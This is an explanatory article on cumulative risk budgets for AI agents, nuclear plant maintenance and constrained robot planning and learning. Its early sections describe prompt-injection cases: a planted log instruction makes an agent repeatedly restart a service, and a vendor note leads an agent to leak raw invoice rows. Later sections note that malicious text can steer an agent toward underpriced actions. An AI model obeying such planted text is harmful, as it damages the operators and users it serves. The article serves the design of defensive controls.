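# Risk budgets that cap the cumulative harm of AI actions over a time window

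## What a cumulative risk budget is and how its arithmetic works

A cumulative risk budget is a fixed limit on the total estimated harm that an automated system may cause within a set period. The estimated harm of each action is subtracted from the budget, and when too little remains, further actions are blocked or referred to a person. Limits of this kind appear in nuclear plant maintenance, robot planning and securities trading. Since about 2025, researchers have also proposed them for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them send messages, move money or change records.

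The idea is older in computer security. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. The report proposed building acceptable risk into decisions about who may access what, but few organisations took it up. Du and colleagues suspect that ordinary permissions worked well enough for people, who, unlike AI agents, act at a limited speed and have reason to fear an audit.

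### Why approval of single actions can miss harm

Most controls on agents examine one proposed action at a time. Du and colleagues give a simple case where this fails. An attacker plants an instruction in a log file, and the agent that reads the log repeatedly restarts a service it has permission to restart. Each restart passes the check, but together they keep the service offline. Huang's student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026) imagines the record of such a failure, which shows forty-seven approvals from the user but not what the approved actions were leading to. The position paper *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) starts from the same observation and argues that regulators should look at how long an agent runs unattended, because developers can already spot and remove actions that are harmful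 by themselves.

A risk budget can miss harm that comes from how steps combine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a vendor's note leads it to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the tool is permitted and the recipient is approved. Adding up the risk of each step would not reveal the harm unless the estimate for the final email took the file's origin into account. In the paper's exploratory study, 80 unpaid volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional approval prompt let through 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%), while those who also saw the tool's exact inputs, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps let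 through 39. Some of the unsafe requests were recognisable without any history, so 55% is not the rate at which people miss harmful combinations of steps.

A budget is for the first problem, where the steps are individually tolerable and there are too many of them.

### One week of charges

Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds, write to customers and delete database records, and gives it a risk budget of $1,000 a week. The *charge* for an action is the amount it takes out of the budget. Here the charge is the action's expected loss, which is the chance that it goes wrong multiplied by the cost if it does.

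| Action | Chance of harm | Loss if harm occurs | Charge | Number in the week | Total charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 1% | $50 | $0.50 | 400 | $200 |
| Email | 0.1% | $2,000 | $2 | 150 | $300 |
| Record deletion | 0.05% | $200,000 | $100 | 5 | $500 |
| All actions | | | | 555 | $1,000 |

The *ledger* is the running record of charges and the remaining balance. It shows $800 left after the 400 refunds, $500 after the 150 emails, and nothing after the fifth deletion. The *gate* checks each action the agent proposes before it runs. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), the gate allows an action only if its charge is no larger than the remaining balance, and then subtracts the charge. Otherwise, it blocks the action, sends it to a person, or substitutes a *safe default*, a less consequential action with the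 same purpose.

So the 401st refund does not run, although it is no riskier than the 400 before it. Instead, the agent can draft the payment for someone to approve. Similarly, it can save an email as a draft or log a proposed deletion. Chen wants the contract to fix these substitutes in advance. The charge in that scheme measures how much riskier an action is than its substitute, so an operator who could choose the substitute afterwards could pick one that made the charge look small. When a person approves an action beyond the budget, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose that the person create a separate, audited allowance. Topping up the ordinary one would hide the difference between risk that somebody accepted and risk that got through without approval.

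The gate can also block actions before the balance reaches zero. With $60 left on Thursday, the agent can't run a deletion, but it can still send 30 emails or issue 120 refunds. The rule doesn't rank actions by usefulness, so if the agent starts the week with ten deletions, customers get no refunds until the following week.

The charge comes out of the budget whether or not harm follows, so 400 refunds that all prove correct still use up $200 of it. Software engineers use a related device, the error budget, but they deduct failures only after they happen. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a guide to setting reliability targets, gives the example of a service that must answer 99.9% of requests successfully. Over four weeks and 3 million requests, it may fail 3,000 times, and an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses up half of that. Deducting failures afterwards is reasonable for a web page that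 somebody can reload, but it is too late for a deleted record, which is why Mohammadi and Bindschaedler insist on charging before the action takes effect.

Charging first creates a bookkeeping problem when an agent proposes two actions at once. If $100 remains, two deletions may each pass the check even though their combined charge exceeds $100. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger therefore reserves the charge before the action starts, confirms it on completion and returns it if the action is cancelled. Commercial spending controls can be looser. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, the documentation for payment cards that businesses issue through Stripe, warns that a purchase may take up to 30 seconds to appear in the running total, and that a tip or fee posted later can push a card over its limit.

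A budget also needs a window and a scope. The *window* is the period over which charges add up, here a week. The *scope* is the set of agents, accounts and kinds of action that draw on the same budget. Scope is easy to get wrong. If the shop starts a second agent with its own ledger, it doubles the budget to $2,000 without anyone deciding to. Stripe applies a cardholder's limit across all of that person's cards, and counts spending on a replaced card toward the new card's limit. Chen would write the scope into the contract by legal entity, rolling period, category of action, and currency or type of asset.

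### Thresholds, rate limits and caps

Several familiar controls resemble a risk budget, and the shop's week shows where they part from it.

A per-action threshold compares each action with a fixed limit and keeps no total. If the shop forbids any action with an expected loss above $100, all three kinds pass, no matter how often they are repeated. The rule would allow a thousand deletions in a week, with a total expected loss of $100,000. Lowering the threshold to $99 would ban deletions altogether. Splitting an action into smaller ones can also get around a threshold, since five $10 refunds can pass where one $50 refund would not. Splitting doesn't help against a budget as long as the charge is proportional to the amount, because five charges of $0.10 add up to the same $0.50 charged for one $50 refund.

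A rate limit keeps a total, but it counts actions rather than expected loss. The week in the table has 555 actions, and a limit of 555 a week would equally permit 555 refunds, with an expected loss of $277.50, or 555 deletions, with an expected loss of $55,500. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler argue that a control that treats every action as one unit is unsafe if it bases the unit on mild actions and unusable if it bases it on the worst ones.

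Money caps add up the face value of payments. If each refund is for $50, the 400 refunds move $20,000, of which the shop expects to lose $200. The emails and deletions account for four-fifths of the week's risk, but the cap doesn't limit them because they move no money. A token cap limits how much text a model processes, which is even less closely related to harm, because a long analysis may change nothing outside the model while a short command can erase a table. Chen therefore leaves token generation out of the budget and counts only actions with external effects. Du and colleagues count tokens, but as a sign that a task is running unusually long. Both kinds of cap are easy to enforce and worth having. The cases on trading and spending cover how they have performed against actual losses.

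### Expected loss and the chance of any harm

The shop's budget is in dollars of expected loss. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for monitoring AI systems, defines AI risk in the same way, as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a specified time horizon. The shop's expected loss for the week is the loss in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, summed over all outcomes.

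In any one version of the week, the total loss is the sum of the losses from the individual actions. It makes no difference whether one adds over actions first or over versions of the week first, and so

E[L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[Lₙ],

where Lᵢ is the loss from action i and E stands for the expected value. Independence appears nowhere in this argument. Take the five deletions. If they fail independently, there is about a 0.25% chance that at least one does, nearly always at a cost of $200,000, and the expected loss is $500. Now suppose that they can only fail together, because all five rely on the same faulty backup. The chance of failure falls to 0.05%, the cost rises to $1,000,000, and the expected loss is again $500. The ledger can add charges without knowing which of these worlds it is in. The shop's owner would still like to know, since the worst case has grown fivefold.

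A $1,000 budget therefore limits the chance of a large loss but not its size, since one bad deletion costs the shop $200,000. Because losses cannot be negative, the chance that the week's loss reaches some amount X is at most $1,000 divided by X (Markov's inequality). That chance is at most 10% for $10,000 and at most 0.5% for $200,000, regardless of how the failures depend on one another. These limits are crude. For example, if failures are independent, the actual chance of losing at least $200,000 is about half the limit.

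If errors are independent, no email or deletion goes wrong in about 86% of weeks, and in those weeks the shop loses around $200 on refunds, far below the average weekly loss. Its losses could stay well below $1,000 a week for months, and the shop would learn almost nothing about whether $100 was the right charge for a deletion.

A budget can also cap the probability that any harm happens at all. Each charge is then a probability. The charges can be added because the chance of at least one harm is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, a rule called the union bound. This rule follows from the addition of expected values. The expected number of harms in a week is the sum of their probabilities. Whenever any harm happens, the number of harms is at least one, so the chance of any harm cannot exceed the expected number.

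For the five deletions, the sum is 5 × 0.05% = 0.25%. The true chance of at least one failure can't be higher than this. If failures are independent, the sum is almost exactly right. If they only occur together, the true chance is 0.05% and the sum is five times too high.

For the whole week the bound collapses:

400 × 0.01 + 150 × 0.001 + 5 × 0.0005 = 4.1525.

This total is useless as an upper limit on the chance of at least one harm, because no probability exceeds 1. It does work as an expected count, which means the shop should expect about four mishaps a week, nearly all of them bad refunds. Without knowing how the failures depend on one another, we can say only that the chance of at least one harm is between 1%, the largest single probability in the table, and 100%. If the failures were independent, it would be 98.5%.

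Measuring harm only by its probability gives a lost $50 the same weight as a lost $200,000. The shop can fix this by narrowing what counts as harm. If only losses of $2,000 or more count, refunds are excluded and the week's probabilities sum to 15.25%. If only bad deletions count, the sum is 0.25%, and a weekly budget of 1% would cover twenty deletions. A probability budget suits an event that the operator does not want even once, while a dollar budget suits a mixture of large and small losses. The shop can also keep both budgets and require each action to fit within both.

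Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, uses the probability currency for agents that create further agents as they work, where nobody can list the actions in advance. The system starts with a total allowance δ. Before it approves action i, it assigns that action an allowance aᵢ, which must satisfy

P(Hᵢ | everything known before approval) ≤ aᵢ,

where Hᵢ is the event that action i causes the catastrophe in question, and the allowances may never sum to more than δ. The chance of any catastrophe is then at most δ. The proof takes the first n actions and applies the union bound. It rewrites each probability as the average of the conditional probabilities above, replaces each of those with its ceiling aᵢ, and notes that the ceilings sum to at most δ. Since this holds for every n, it holds for the whole run. The actions may depend on each other, and the agent may choose each one in the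 light of all that came before.

Wang's proof requires every charge to be valid given that history. A charge of 0.05%, based on the average deletion, is too low if the agent tends to select dangerous ones, so the scheme's weak point is the quality of its estimates. The dollar version has the same proof and weakness.

### Task, calendar and rolling windows

A budget also needs a start and an end, and the simplest window is a single task. Du and colleagues keep their totals from when an agent receives a request until it finishes or stops. This fits work with a clear end and limits the harm from any one hijacked task, but it doesn't limit the number of tasks. If the shop gave its agent $1,000 per task and the agent handled thirty tasks a week, the weekly exposure could reach $30,000.

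*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021), a paper on robot planning, requires the chance of a collision during the first T steps to stay below ρ₀ + δT, where ρ₀ is a fixed allowance and δ (here a rate, unlike Wang's δ) is the amount added at each step. Setting δ to zero gives a budget per task, and setting ρ₀ to zero gives a budget per million steps or per hour. When the allowance grows over time, unused budget accumulates during quiet periods. At $1,000 a week, the shop's agent would gain about $6 of allowance an hour, and after three idle weeks it could spend $3,000 at once unless the shop also capped the balance.

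Calendar windows avoid the build-up by resetting the budget at a fixed time. They are easy to explain, and Google notes that they match how businesses plan. Their weakness is that an agent can spend one full budget just before the reset and another just after. Suppose the shop's budget resets at midnight on Sunday. The agent spends its $1,000 on ten deletions between 11.30 and midnight, then spends the new $1,000 on ten more by 12.30. The gate's rule allows all twenty, so the shop takes on $2,000 of expected loss in about an hour, with up to a 1% chance of a bad deletion.

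Rate limits have the same problem. Scrimba, a site for programming courses, reports a test in which a fixed window with a limit of 100 requests let 200 through across the boundary between two windows, while a limiter that kept a log of the most recent requests let through 100. Fixed windows remain in use because they need only one counter and one timestamp per client. According to Scrimba, people usually choose a limit low enough that the system can handle twice that many requests. Similarly, a shop that can tolerate at most $1,000 of risk in an hour would set its calendar budget at $500.

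A rolling window always covers the past seven days. Each charge drops out a week after it is made, so the agent that spent everything late on Sunday has nothing to spend until late the following Sunday. Charges in any seven-day period cannot exceed $1,000, whereas the calendar rule can allow $2,000. A rolling window requires a ledger that stores each charge with its time. Google prefers rolling windows for reliability targets, reasoning that users do not forget an outage on the last day of a month when a new month begins. It also advises using whole numbers of weeks, since a 30-day window sometimes contains four weekends and sometimes five.

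*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a rolling window in a stricter setting. Its monitor labels each control step good or bad and allows at most M bad steps in any W consecutive steps. An equation sets the ratio of M to W from the safety margin that the good steps maintain and the highest risk the vehicle may run. The shop's $1,000 figure was chosen without such an equation.

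Even a rolling window lets an agent use its entire budget in one minute, and the budget eventually renews under any window. A budget that allows a 1% chance of a bad deletion each week allows up to a 52% chance over a year by the union bound, or about 41% if the weeks are independent. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler observe that short windows restrain bursts and long ones restrain slow campaigns, which is a reason to use more than one. With limits of $200 in any rolling day and $1,000 in any rolling week, an agent can make at most two deletions in an hour, and if it spends its full daily allowance, it reaches the weekly limit on the fifth day.

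## Nuclear plant maintenance under a limit on accumulated risk

A nuclear plant running with a broken safety pump accumulates risk by the hour, unlike the shop's agent, which adds risk each time it acts. Since 2007, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has accepted a method that turns a limit on this accumulated risk into a deadline for the repair.

The technical specifications in a US reactor's licence list the minimum equipment the plant needs to operate safely. When something on the list fails or goes out for maintenance, the operator has a set *completion time*, such as 72 hours or seven days, to restore it. An operator that misses the deadline usually has to shut the reactor down. The completion time stays the same whatever else is out of service, so it can be too long when several things are broken and needlessly short when everything else works.

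A *risk-informed completion time* lets the operator run past the fixed time if a calculation shows the added risk is small enough. The method comes from NEI 06-09, guidance that the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute issued in November 2006. The NRC's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk* (2007) reproduce the guidance and record how NRC advisers questioned it. NRC staff accepted the guidance in May 2007, with conditions. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a template for approving applications from individual plants, contains the licence wording for a version from 2018. The NRC has approved programmes that use the method at some plants.

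### From a plant model to a deadline

The calculation starts from a *plant risk model*, which the industry calls a probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a fire or a loss of outside power, and estimate how often each occurs. They then use failure rates for individual components to work out how likely the safety systems are to fail when they are needed. Adding up the frequencies of all the combinations of events and failures that would damage the core gives the *core damage frequency*, the number of core-damaging accidents expected per year of operation. A second figure, the large early release frequency, covers accidents that would release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby could leave.

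To find the risk of having particular equipment out of service, the operator marks that equipment as failed and solves the model again. In the guidance, a configuration is the state of all the equipment at a given moment. The South Texas Project, a pilot plant for the method, had solved more than 20,000 configurations in advance and stored the results in a database. An engineer was on call at all hours to handle any configuration not in the database.

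The operator then subtracts a baseline, the core damage frequency with every component available, and multiplies the difference by the time spent in the configuration:

incremental core damage probability = (frequency in this configuration − baseline frequency) × time.

This product is charged against a budget of 10⁻⁵, or one chance in 100,000. The guidance sets other thresholds around that limit.

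| Quantity | Core damage | Large early release | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added probability since the outage began | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | Take extra precautions |
| Added probability since the outage began | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | Treat the deadline as missed, which usually means shutting down |
| Frequency at any moment | 10⁻³ a year | 10⁻⁴ a year | Never enter by choice; after a breakdown, limit how far and how long it lasts |
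| Time since the outage began | 30 days | 30 days | Treat the deadline as missed |

Whichever threshold the plant reaches first applies. The precautions can include postponing other risky work or speeding up the repair.

Several rules increase the risk counted against the limit. The operator may not assume that anyone will repair the equipment in time to help in an accident. Precautions reduce the counted risk only if the model includes them and the plant has written procedures for them. A broken component normally counts as completely failed. For example, NRC staff said that a pump that delivers too little pressure in a test counts as failed, because the cause may be unknown and the pump may get worse. But a valve that closes too slowly can count as working if its job is to be closed and somebody has already secured it closed.

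### A ten-day allowance

Suppose the loss of one pump adds 3.65 × 10⁻⁴ a year to the core damage frequency, and the release figures are too low to matter. Dividing by 365 gives 10⁻⁶ a day. The outage reaches the trigger for precautions after one day and the limit after ten:

10⁻⁵ ÷ (3.65 × 10⁻⁴ per year) = 0.0274 years = 10 days.

If the fixed completion time was 72 hours, the operator has gained a week.

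A second component then fails at the end of day four. In the model, the increase for both outages together is 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ a day. The first four days have used 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the remaining 6 × 10⁻⁶ will last three days, so the deadline moves from day ten to day seven. The operator has to solve the model again to get the new rate, instead of adding up the increases for each outage alone. If the second component was the backup for the first, losing both may be far worse than the sum.

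When two items are out of service, repairing one slows the accumulation of risk, but the count toward the limit restarts only when every item that has been out longer than its own fixed time is back in service. Otherwise, an operator could keep one item or another out of service indefinitely and never reach the limit.

After an unplanned failure, staff have up to 12 hours to recalculate the deadline, or less if a fixed completion time is shorter. Had the second component failed at the end of day nine, the remaining 10⁻⁶ would have been used up in exactly those 12 hours. If the new deadline has already passed, staff begin the shutdown steps at once. In the NRC template's example, the operator then has 36 hours to complete them.

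### The frequency ceiling and the 30-day maximum

For planned maintenance, an operator may not choose a configuration with a core damage frequency of 10⁻³ a year or more. Below that rate the allowance lasts at least 3.65 days, which prevents the operator from using it all up in a short burst, something an agent with a rolling budget can do.

The 30-day maximum matters for outages that add little risk, because a configuration that adds 10⁻⁵ a year would take a full year to use up its allowance. The guidance gives practical reasons for stopping at 30 days. Some fixed completion times were already that long, complicated repairs can take a month, and a plant with equipment missing doesn't match its design.

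The 30-day maximum also gives some protection against bad estimates, because it doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the true increase in that last configuration is 10⁻⁴ a year, ten times the calculated figure. A year-long outage would add a probability of 10⁻⁴, ten times the limit, but a 30-day outage would add only 8.2 × 10⁻⁶. The maximum gives no protection when the calculated allowance is already shorter than 30 days. With the same tenfold error, the pump outage would add 10⁻⁴ in its ten days.

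### Adding up the outages

Each outage has its own allowance of 10⁻⁵, so a plant could use many allowances in a year. At least every 24 months, the operator adds up the risk from all outages that ran past their fixed times and converts it to a yearly average. This average must stay below 10⁻⁵ a year for core damage and 10⁻⁶ for large early releases. The total frequencies from all causes must stay below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ a year, respectively.

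One fully used allowance a year reaches the first of these limits. Three in two years would average 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year and exceed it, but the calculation for the third outage would still have permitted that outage. The operator discovers the excess at the review and must take corrective action for the future. Outages that end within their fixed times don't count toward the total.

George Apostolakis, who chaired the advisory subcommittee, asked whether the comparison was consistent with the agency's existing guidance. According to the NRC minutes, the yearly limits came from guidance on plant changes that raise baseline risk, while the new programme adds up temporary extensions. He asked the staff to address the point before the full committee.

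### Breakdowns that may share a cause

Plants duplicate safety equipment so that if one pump fails, another can do its job. Duplication helps less if both pumps contain the same faulty part or the same crew maintained them badly, because both can then fail from the same cause. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* that such failures break the assumption of independence in fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to work out how component failures combine. The probability that one pump fails then depends on whether the other has failed.

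This matters most just after an unexpected breakdown, when nobody knows why the first pump failed. Take the pump that adds 10⁻⁶ a day, and suppose that the loss of its twin as well would raise the figure to 10⁻⁵ a day. If there is a 10% chance that the twin has the same defect and won't work, the expected rate is

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ a day,

and the allowance falls from ten days to a little over five.

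The 2006 guidance didn't require operators to include a higher chance of shared failure in the calculation. They calculated the deadline as if all equipment worked unless they had declared it inoperable, and took extra precautions if they found evidence of a shared cause. NRC staff told the subcommittee that the existing duty to check similar equipment was adequate. Under the later, stricter licence wording, an operator that hasn't finished that check when the fixed time runs out must either include the higher chance of a shared failure or take precautions not already counted in the calculation. Those precautions must support other equipment that can do the same job and, where practicable, reduce the frequency of events that would require that job.

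An operator who chooses precautions can keep the ten-day figure. The precautions may lower the actual risk, but nobody has to calculate by how much, so the recorded number no longer fully reflects the risk.

The operator may not use a calculated deadline, however small the calculated risk, if every redundant part of a system is out and the system can no longer do its job. The 2006 guidance allowed a calculated deadline for unplanned failures in which the equipment was formally inoperable but could still perform its function. The 2018 template excludes any condition in which the function is lost.

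The chance of a shared failure is hard to estimate because such failures are rare. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to share records of these failures between countries. South Texas avoided making the estimate for earthquakes by assuming that seismic failures were fully correlated.

### Missing items and uncertain models

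A deadline is only as accurate as the risk model used to calculate it. The guidance requires operators to include fires, but they can use a deliberately high estimate instead of a detailed model. They may leave out other external hazards if they can argue that these add little risk. Dangers without a usable probability, such as sabotage, are harder to include. The method also leaves out the risks of cold shutdown, so operators can't use it to determine whether stopping the reactor would be safer than running it for another day, though NRC staff listed avoiding unnecessary shutdowns among the programme's benefits.

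Auditors from the agency visited the South Texas plant for three and a half days in June 2006. They found the model and procedures adequate overall, but the model didn't fully cover some licence requirements. The plant couldn't use calculated deadlines for those requirements until it had extended the model. The plant's uncertainty analysis wasn't ready, so the auditors reviewed the plan for it.

Operators must examine uncertainty before starting the programme and again after a substantial update to the model. If a doubtful assumption could significantly change a deadline, they test its effect and use the result to choose precautions. The guidance doesn't require them to shorten the deadline, so the risk counted against the limit need not be a conservative bound. South Texas went further and used worst-case assumptions for what it couldn't model accurately.

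An error that adds the same amount to the baseline and outage frequencies disappears when one is subtracted from the other, but an error that multiplies both does not. If both frequencies are really twice the calculated ones, the difference between them is also twice as large, and the pump should have been allowed five days instead of ten. The NRC template offers some reassurance that most uncertainties affect the baseline and the outage in similar ways, but this helps only with the first kind of error.

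The fixed completion times serve as a fallback. NRC staff considered abolishing them but kept them, partly because an operator who found a fault in the calculating tool would need another rule to follow immediately. If somebody finds a modelling error that significantly affects deadlines, the guidance suspends new extensions until the operator has corrected it. In November 2016, the agency also suspended its approval of the programme's standard application because of concerns from reviews of individual plants, and the 2018 version followed.

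### Conditions that AI agents lack

Too few reactor cores have been damaged for engineers to estimate core damage frequency by counting them. Instead, they calculate it from decades of data on more common failures, such as pumps that don't start, and from the plant's fixed design, which shows how those failures combine. An AI agent's mistakes are harder to separate into component failures because the same language model produces its refunds, emails and deletions. Developers can test an agent thousands of times in simulation, which is an advantage over reactors, but the results cover only the situations they thought to include. A new version of the model may also behave differently enough to make the old results a poor guide.

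The plant's fixed design also allowed South Texas to calculate the risk of its configurations in advance, which isn't possible for an agent whose actions nobody can list beforehand. And a pump failure isn't timed for the most dangerous moment, whereas malicious text can steer an agent toward exactly the action whose risk its operator has set too low.

AI developers could set up outside review, but it would take more than an audit of the ledger. Reviewers compare a nuclear plant's model with a published engineering standard, and the licence requires the operator to get the agency's approval before adopting a calculation method that the agency hasn't already accepted. There is no equivalent standard for estimating the risk of an AI agent's action, and no agreed counterpart to the 10⁻⁵ figure, which is based on the agency's safety goals for reactors.

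A plant can reasonably take twelve hours to recalculate the risk of a broken pump, but an AI agent could take thousands of actions in that time. The rules that don't need a good risk estimate are easier to apply to agents. An operator could set a maximum duration regardless of how much of the budget remains, forbid any action that would remove the last backup, and suspend the budget whenever someone finds a serious error in the risk counted against it.

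## Planners and learning agents that spend a fixed allowance of risk

A gate stops an action that the budget can't cover, but it doesn't help the system choose what to spend the budget on. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have built systems that account for the budget when choosing actions, so that they spend risk where it gains the most.

### Dividing a 1% risk among ten steps

Suppose a robot has to cross a building in ten steps with at most a 1% chance of hitting a wall. Small errors push it off its planned path. If the errors follow a normal distribution, no path is completely safe, because a large enough error is always possible. The 1% limit is a *joint chance constraint*, which caps the probability of breaking any constraint anywhere in the plan. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) plans under such a cap by splitting it into a smaller limit for each step.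 By the union bound, a plan that meets every step's limit also meets the overall cap.

Splitting a 1% risk budget equally over ten steps gives each step 0.1%. If eight of the steps cross open floor and two round tight corners, the planner could instead give each corner 0.45% and each open step 0.0125%, which also totals 1%.

The planner then converts each limit into a distance that the planned path must keep from the wall. For normal errors, the distance is the standard deviation multiplied by a number that grows as the permitted risk shrinks. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, the two splits give these distances:

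| Step | Equal split | Distance | Unequal split | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 2 corners | 0.1% | 31 cm | 0.45% | 26 cm |
| Each of 8 open steps | 0.1% | 31 cm | 0.0125% | 37 cm |

Under the unequal split, the robot can pass 5 cm closer to each corner but must stay 6 cm further from the walls on open floor, where it has room to spare. In an earlier paper, Ono and Williams gave the example of a race car, which can turn a corner faster by taking a more challenging path.

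Their algorithm adjusts the split over several rounds. It starts with equal shares, computes the best path, and checks where that path keeps no more than its required distance, which here happens only at the corners. It then takes back part of the open steps' unused risk and divides it among the corners. If it takes back 30% of each open step's share, the open steps drop to 0.07% and the corners rise to 0.22%. After six such rounds, the shares are very close to those in the table. No round makes the plan worse, but the algorithm may stop short of the best possible split.

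Ono and Williams tested it on 237 random problems with a 5% limit. Its plans failed 3.8% of the time in simulation and took a third of a second to compute. An older, more cautious method failed less than 0.001% of the time, but its plans needed almost four times as much control effort. A sampling method took 212 seconds to produce plans about as good as Ono and Williams's. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) later compared the equal split with the iterative one under a 3% limit. The equal split left most of the permitted risk unused, while the iterative one used nearly all of it.

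These guarantees depend on the error model. If the robot's true standard deviation is 15 cm, the 26 cm distance leaves about a 4% risk at each corner instead of 0.45%.

### The constrained Markov decision process and the price of risk

Ono and Williams's planner knows in advance how the robot moves and how large its errors tend to be. A learning agent usually has to discover such things by trial and error. The standard way to give it a budget is a *constrained Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Each action earns a reward r and incurs a cost c. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that will

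maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] while keeping E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where d is the budget for a run of T steps and E is the average over runs.

Many training methods turn the limit into a penalty. The agent maximises reward minus λ times harm, where λ is called the *multiplier*. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that saves five minutes and carries 2 units of expected harm. If λ is 1, the shortcut is worth 5 − (1 × 2) = 3 minutes and the robot takes it. If λ is 3, the shortcut is worth 5 − (3 × 2) = −1 and the robot goes the long way. Training raises λ while the average harm is above the budget and lowers it while the average is below.

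The multiplier, which sets how heavily risk counts against reward, depends on how tight the budget is. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) measured it for a system that chooses among controllers and must limit their average overshoot. Without a limit, the system overshot by about 2 cm, so a 2 cm limit hardly mattered and the multiplier was 0.11. With a 0.5 cm limit, the multiplier was 6.04. No choice of controllers could achieve an average below 0.44 cm, so the system had almost no easy way left to reduce overshoot.

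### Average limits and limits on every run

An agent that causes no harm in 90% of runs and 100 units of harm in the other 10% causes 10 units on average. It meets a limit of 10 on average harm, even though one run in ten causes ten times that much.

A limit on average cost can permit a far larger overrun if it is rare enough, and *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs such cases. For example, an action that costs 5,000 once in a thousand times has an average cost of 5, which is within a budget of 10. Limiting the probability of going over budget has a different weakness, because once a run has exceeded the budget, further cost doesn't change whether it counts as a failure, and the agent has no reason to stop adding to it.

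Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, wanted a limit that holds on every run. Their method (the name is short for "safety augmented") adds the remaining budget to the state that the agent observes. The balance z starts at d and falls by the cost of each action:

z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ.

The full version also allows discounting, but the experiments did not use it. The agent receives its normal reward while z is at least zero, and a large penalty at every step while z is below zero.

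A robot with 35 units left in its risk budget should perhaps behave differently from one at the same corner with 2 left. An ordinary policy receives the same state in both cases, but adding the remaining balance to the state lets the agent learn to tell them apart. This method changes only the environment, so developers can use it with existing learning algorithms. An agent trained on many different starting balances can also work under a new budget without retraining.

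Sootla and colleagues proved that if the penalty is infinite and some policy can avoid it, the best policy stays within budget with probability one. Software can't use an infinite penalty, so they used finite ones, such as 200 in a task where ordinary scores were between 0 and 1 per step. The proof doesn't cover the approximate policies that this kind of training produces. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that requiring a policy to stay within a limit with probability one can cause trouble for dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind many learning algorithms.

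The 2022 experiments used simulated pendulums, a robot arm and small wheeled robots. In one navigation task with a risk budget of 20, a method that used a multiplier averaged 19.2 during training, but at least a tenth of its runs used 52 or more. The Sauté agent used none of the budget in at least 99% of runs, and its average reward was 2.77 instead of 2.96. The comparison favours Sauté somewhat, because the researchers set the budget at roughly what an agent with no limit used on average, which left the multiplier method little to correct. The Sauté agent still went over budget in a few runs, and the method doesn't prevent overruns while the agent is learning.

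A limit on every run applies only to what is recorded in the ledger. In the pendulum tasks, the charge was calculated from the pole's angle, which was known exactly in the simulator. The shop's charges are estimates, so Sauté would limit every week's charges but not the actual losses.

### Keeping enough budget to finish

The simplest way to enforce a risk budget is to remove every action that would use more than what remains. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) does this for budgets on interventions. The agent can never exceed its budget, because doing nothing is always allowed and uses none of it. A car halfway through a merge has no risk-free option, so its planner has to check before merging whether enough budget remains to finish.

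In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) estimate the least risk budget an agent can expect to use to complete a run after each possible action, and permit the action only if the remaining budget covers it. For example, if an action uses 1 unit but leads to a state that takes at least 5 more to leave, an agent with 4 units left may not take it, although a check based only on the action's immediate risk would allow it.

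When outcomes are random, tracking the exact balance can leave an agent with no permitted action. Suppose the balance is 8, and an action that uses none of it leads with equal probability to a state that needs at least 2 more to finish or to one that needs at least 10. The expected need is 6, so the agent may act. If it reaches the second state, it has 8 left but needs 10, and every action breaks the rule. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore replace the exact balance with a "soft" one, which keeps the agent's initial surplus of 2 over its expected need. The new balance is 4 in the first state and 12 in the second. The two balances average 8, and Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the expected cost stays within the original budget, but a run that reaches the second state may spend 12.

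In tests on 38 simulated tasks, the agent learned only from recorded data and used, on average, 0.57, 0.67 and 0.81 of its budget in the three groups of tasks. Some results varied widely. On one task the figure was 0.79 ± 2.10, which is possible only if some measurements were well above the budget.

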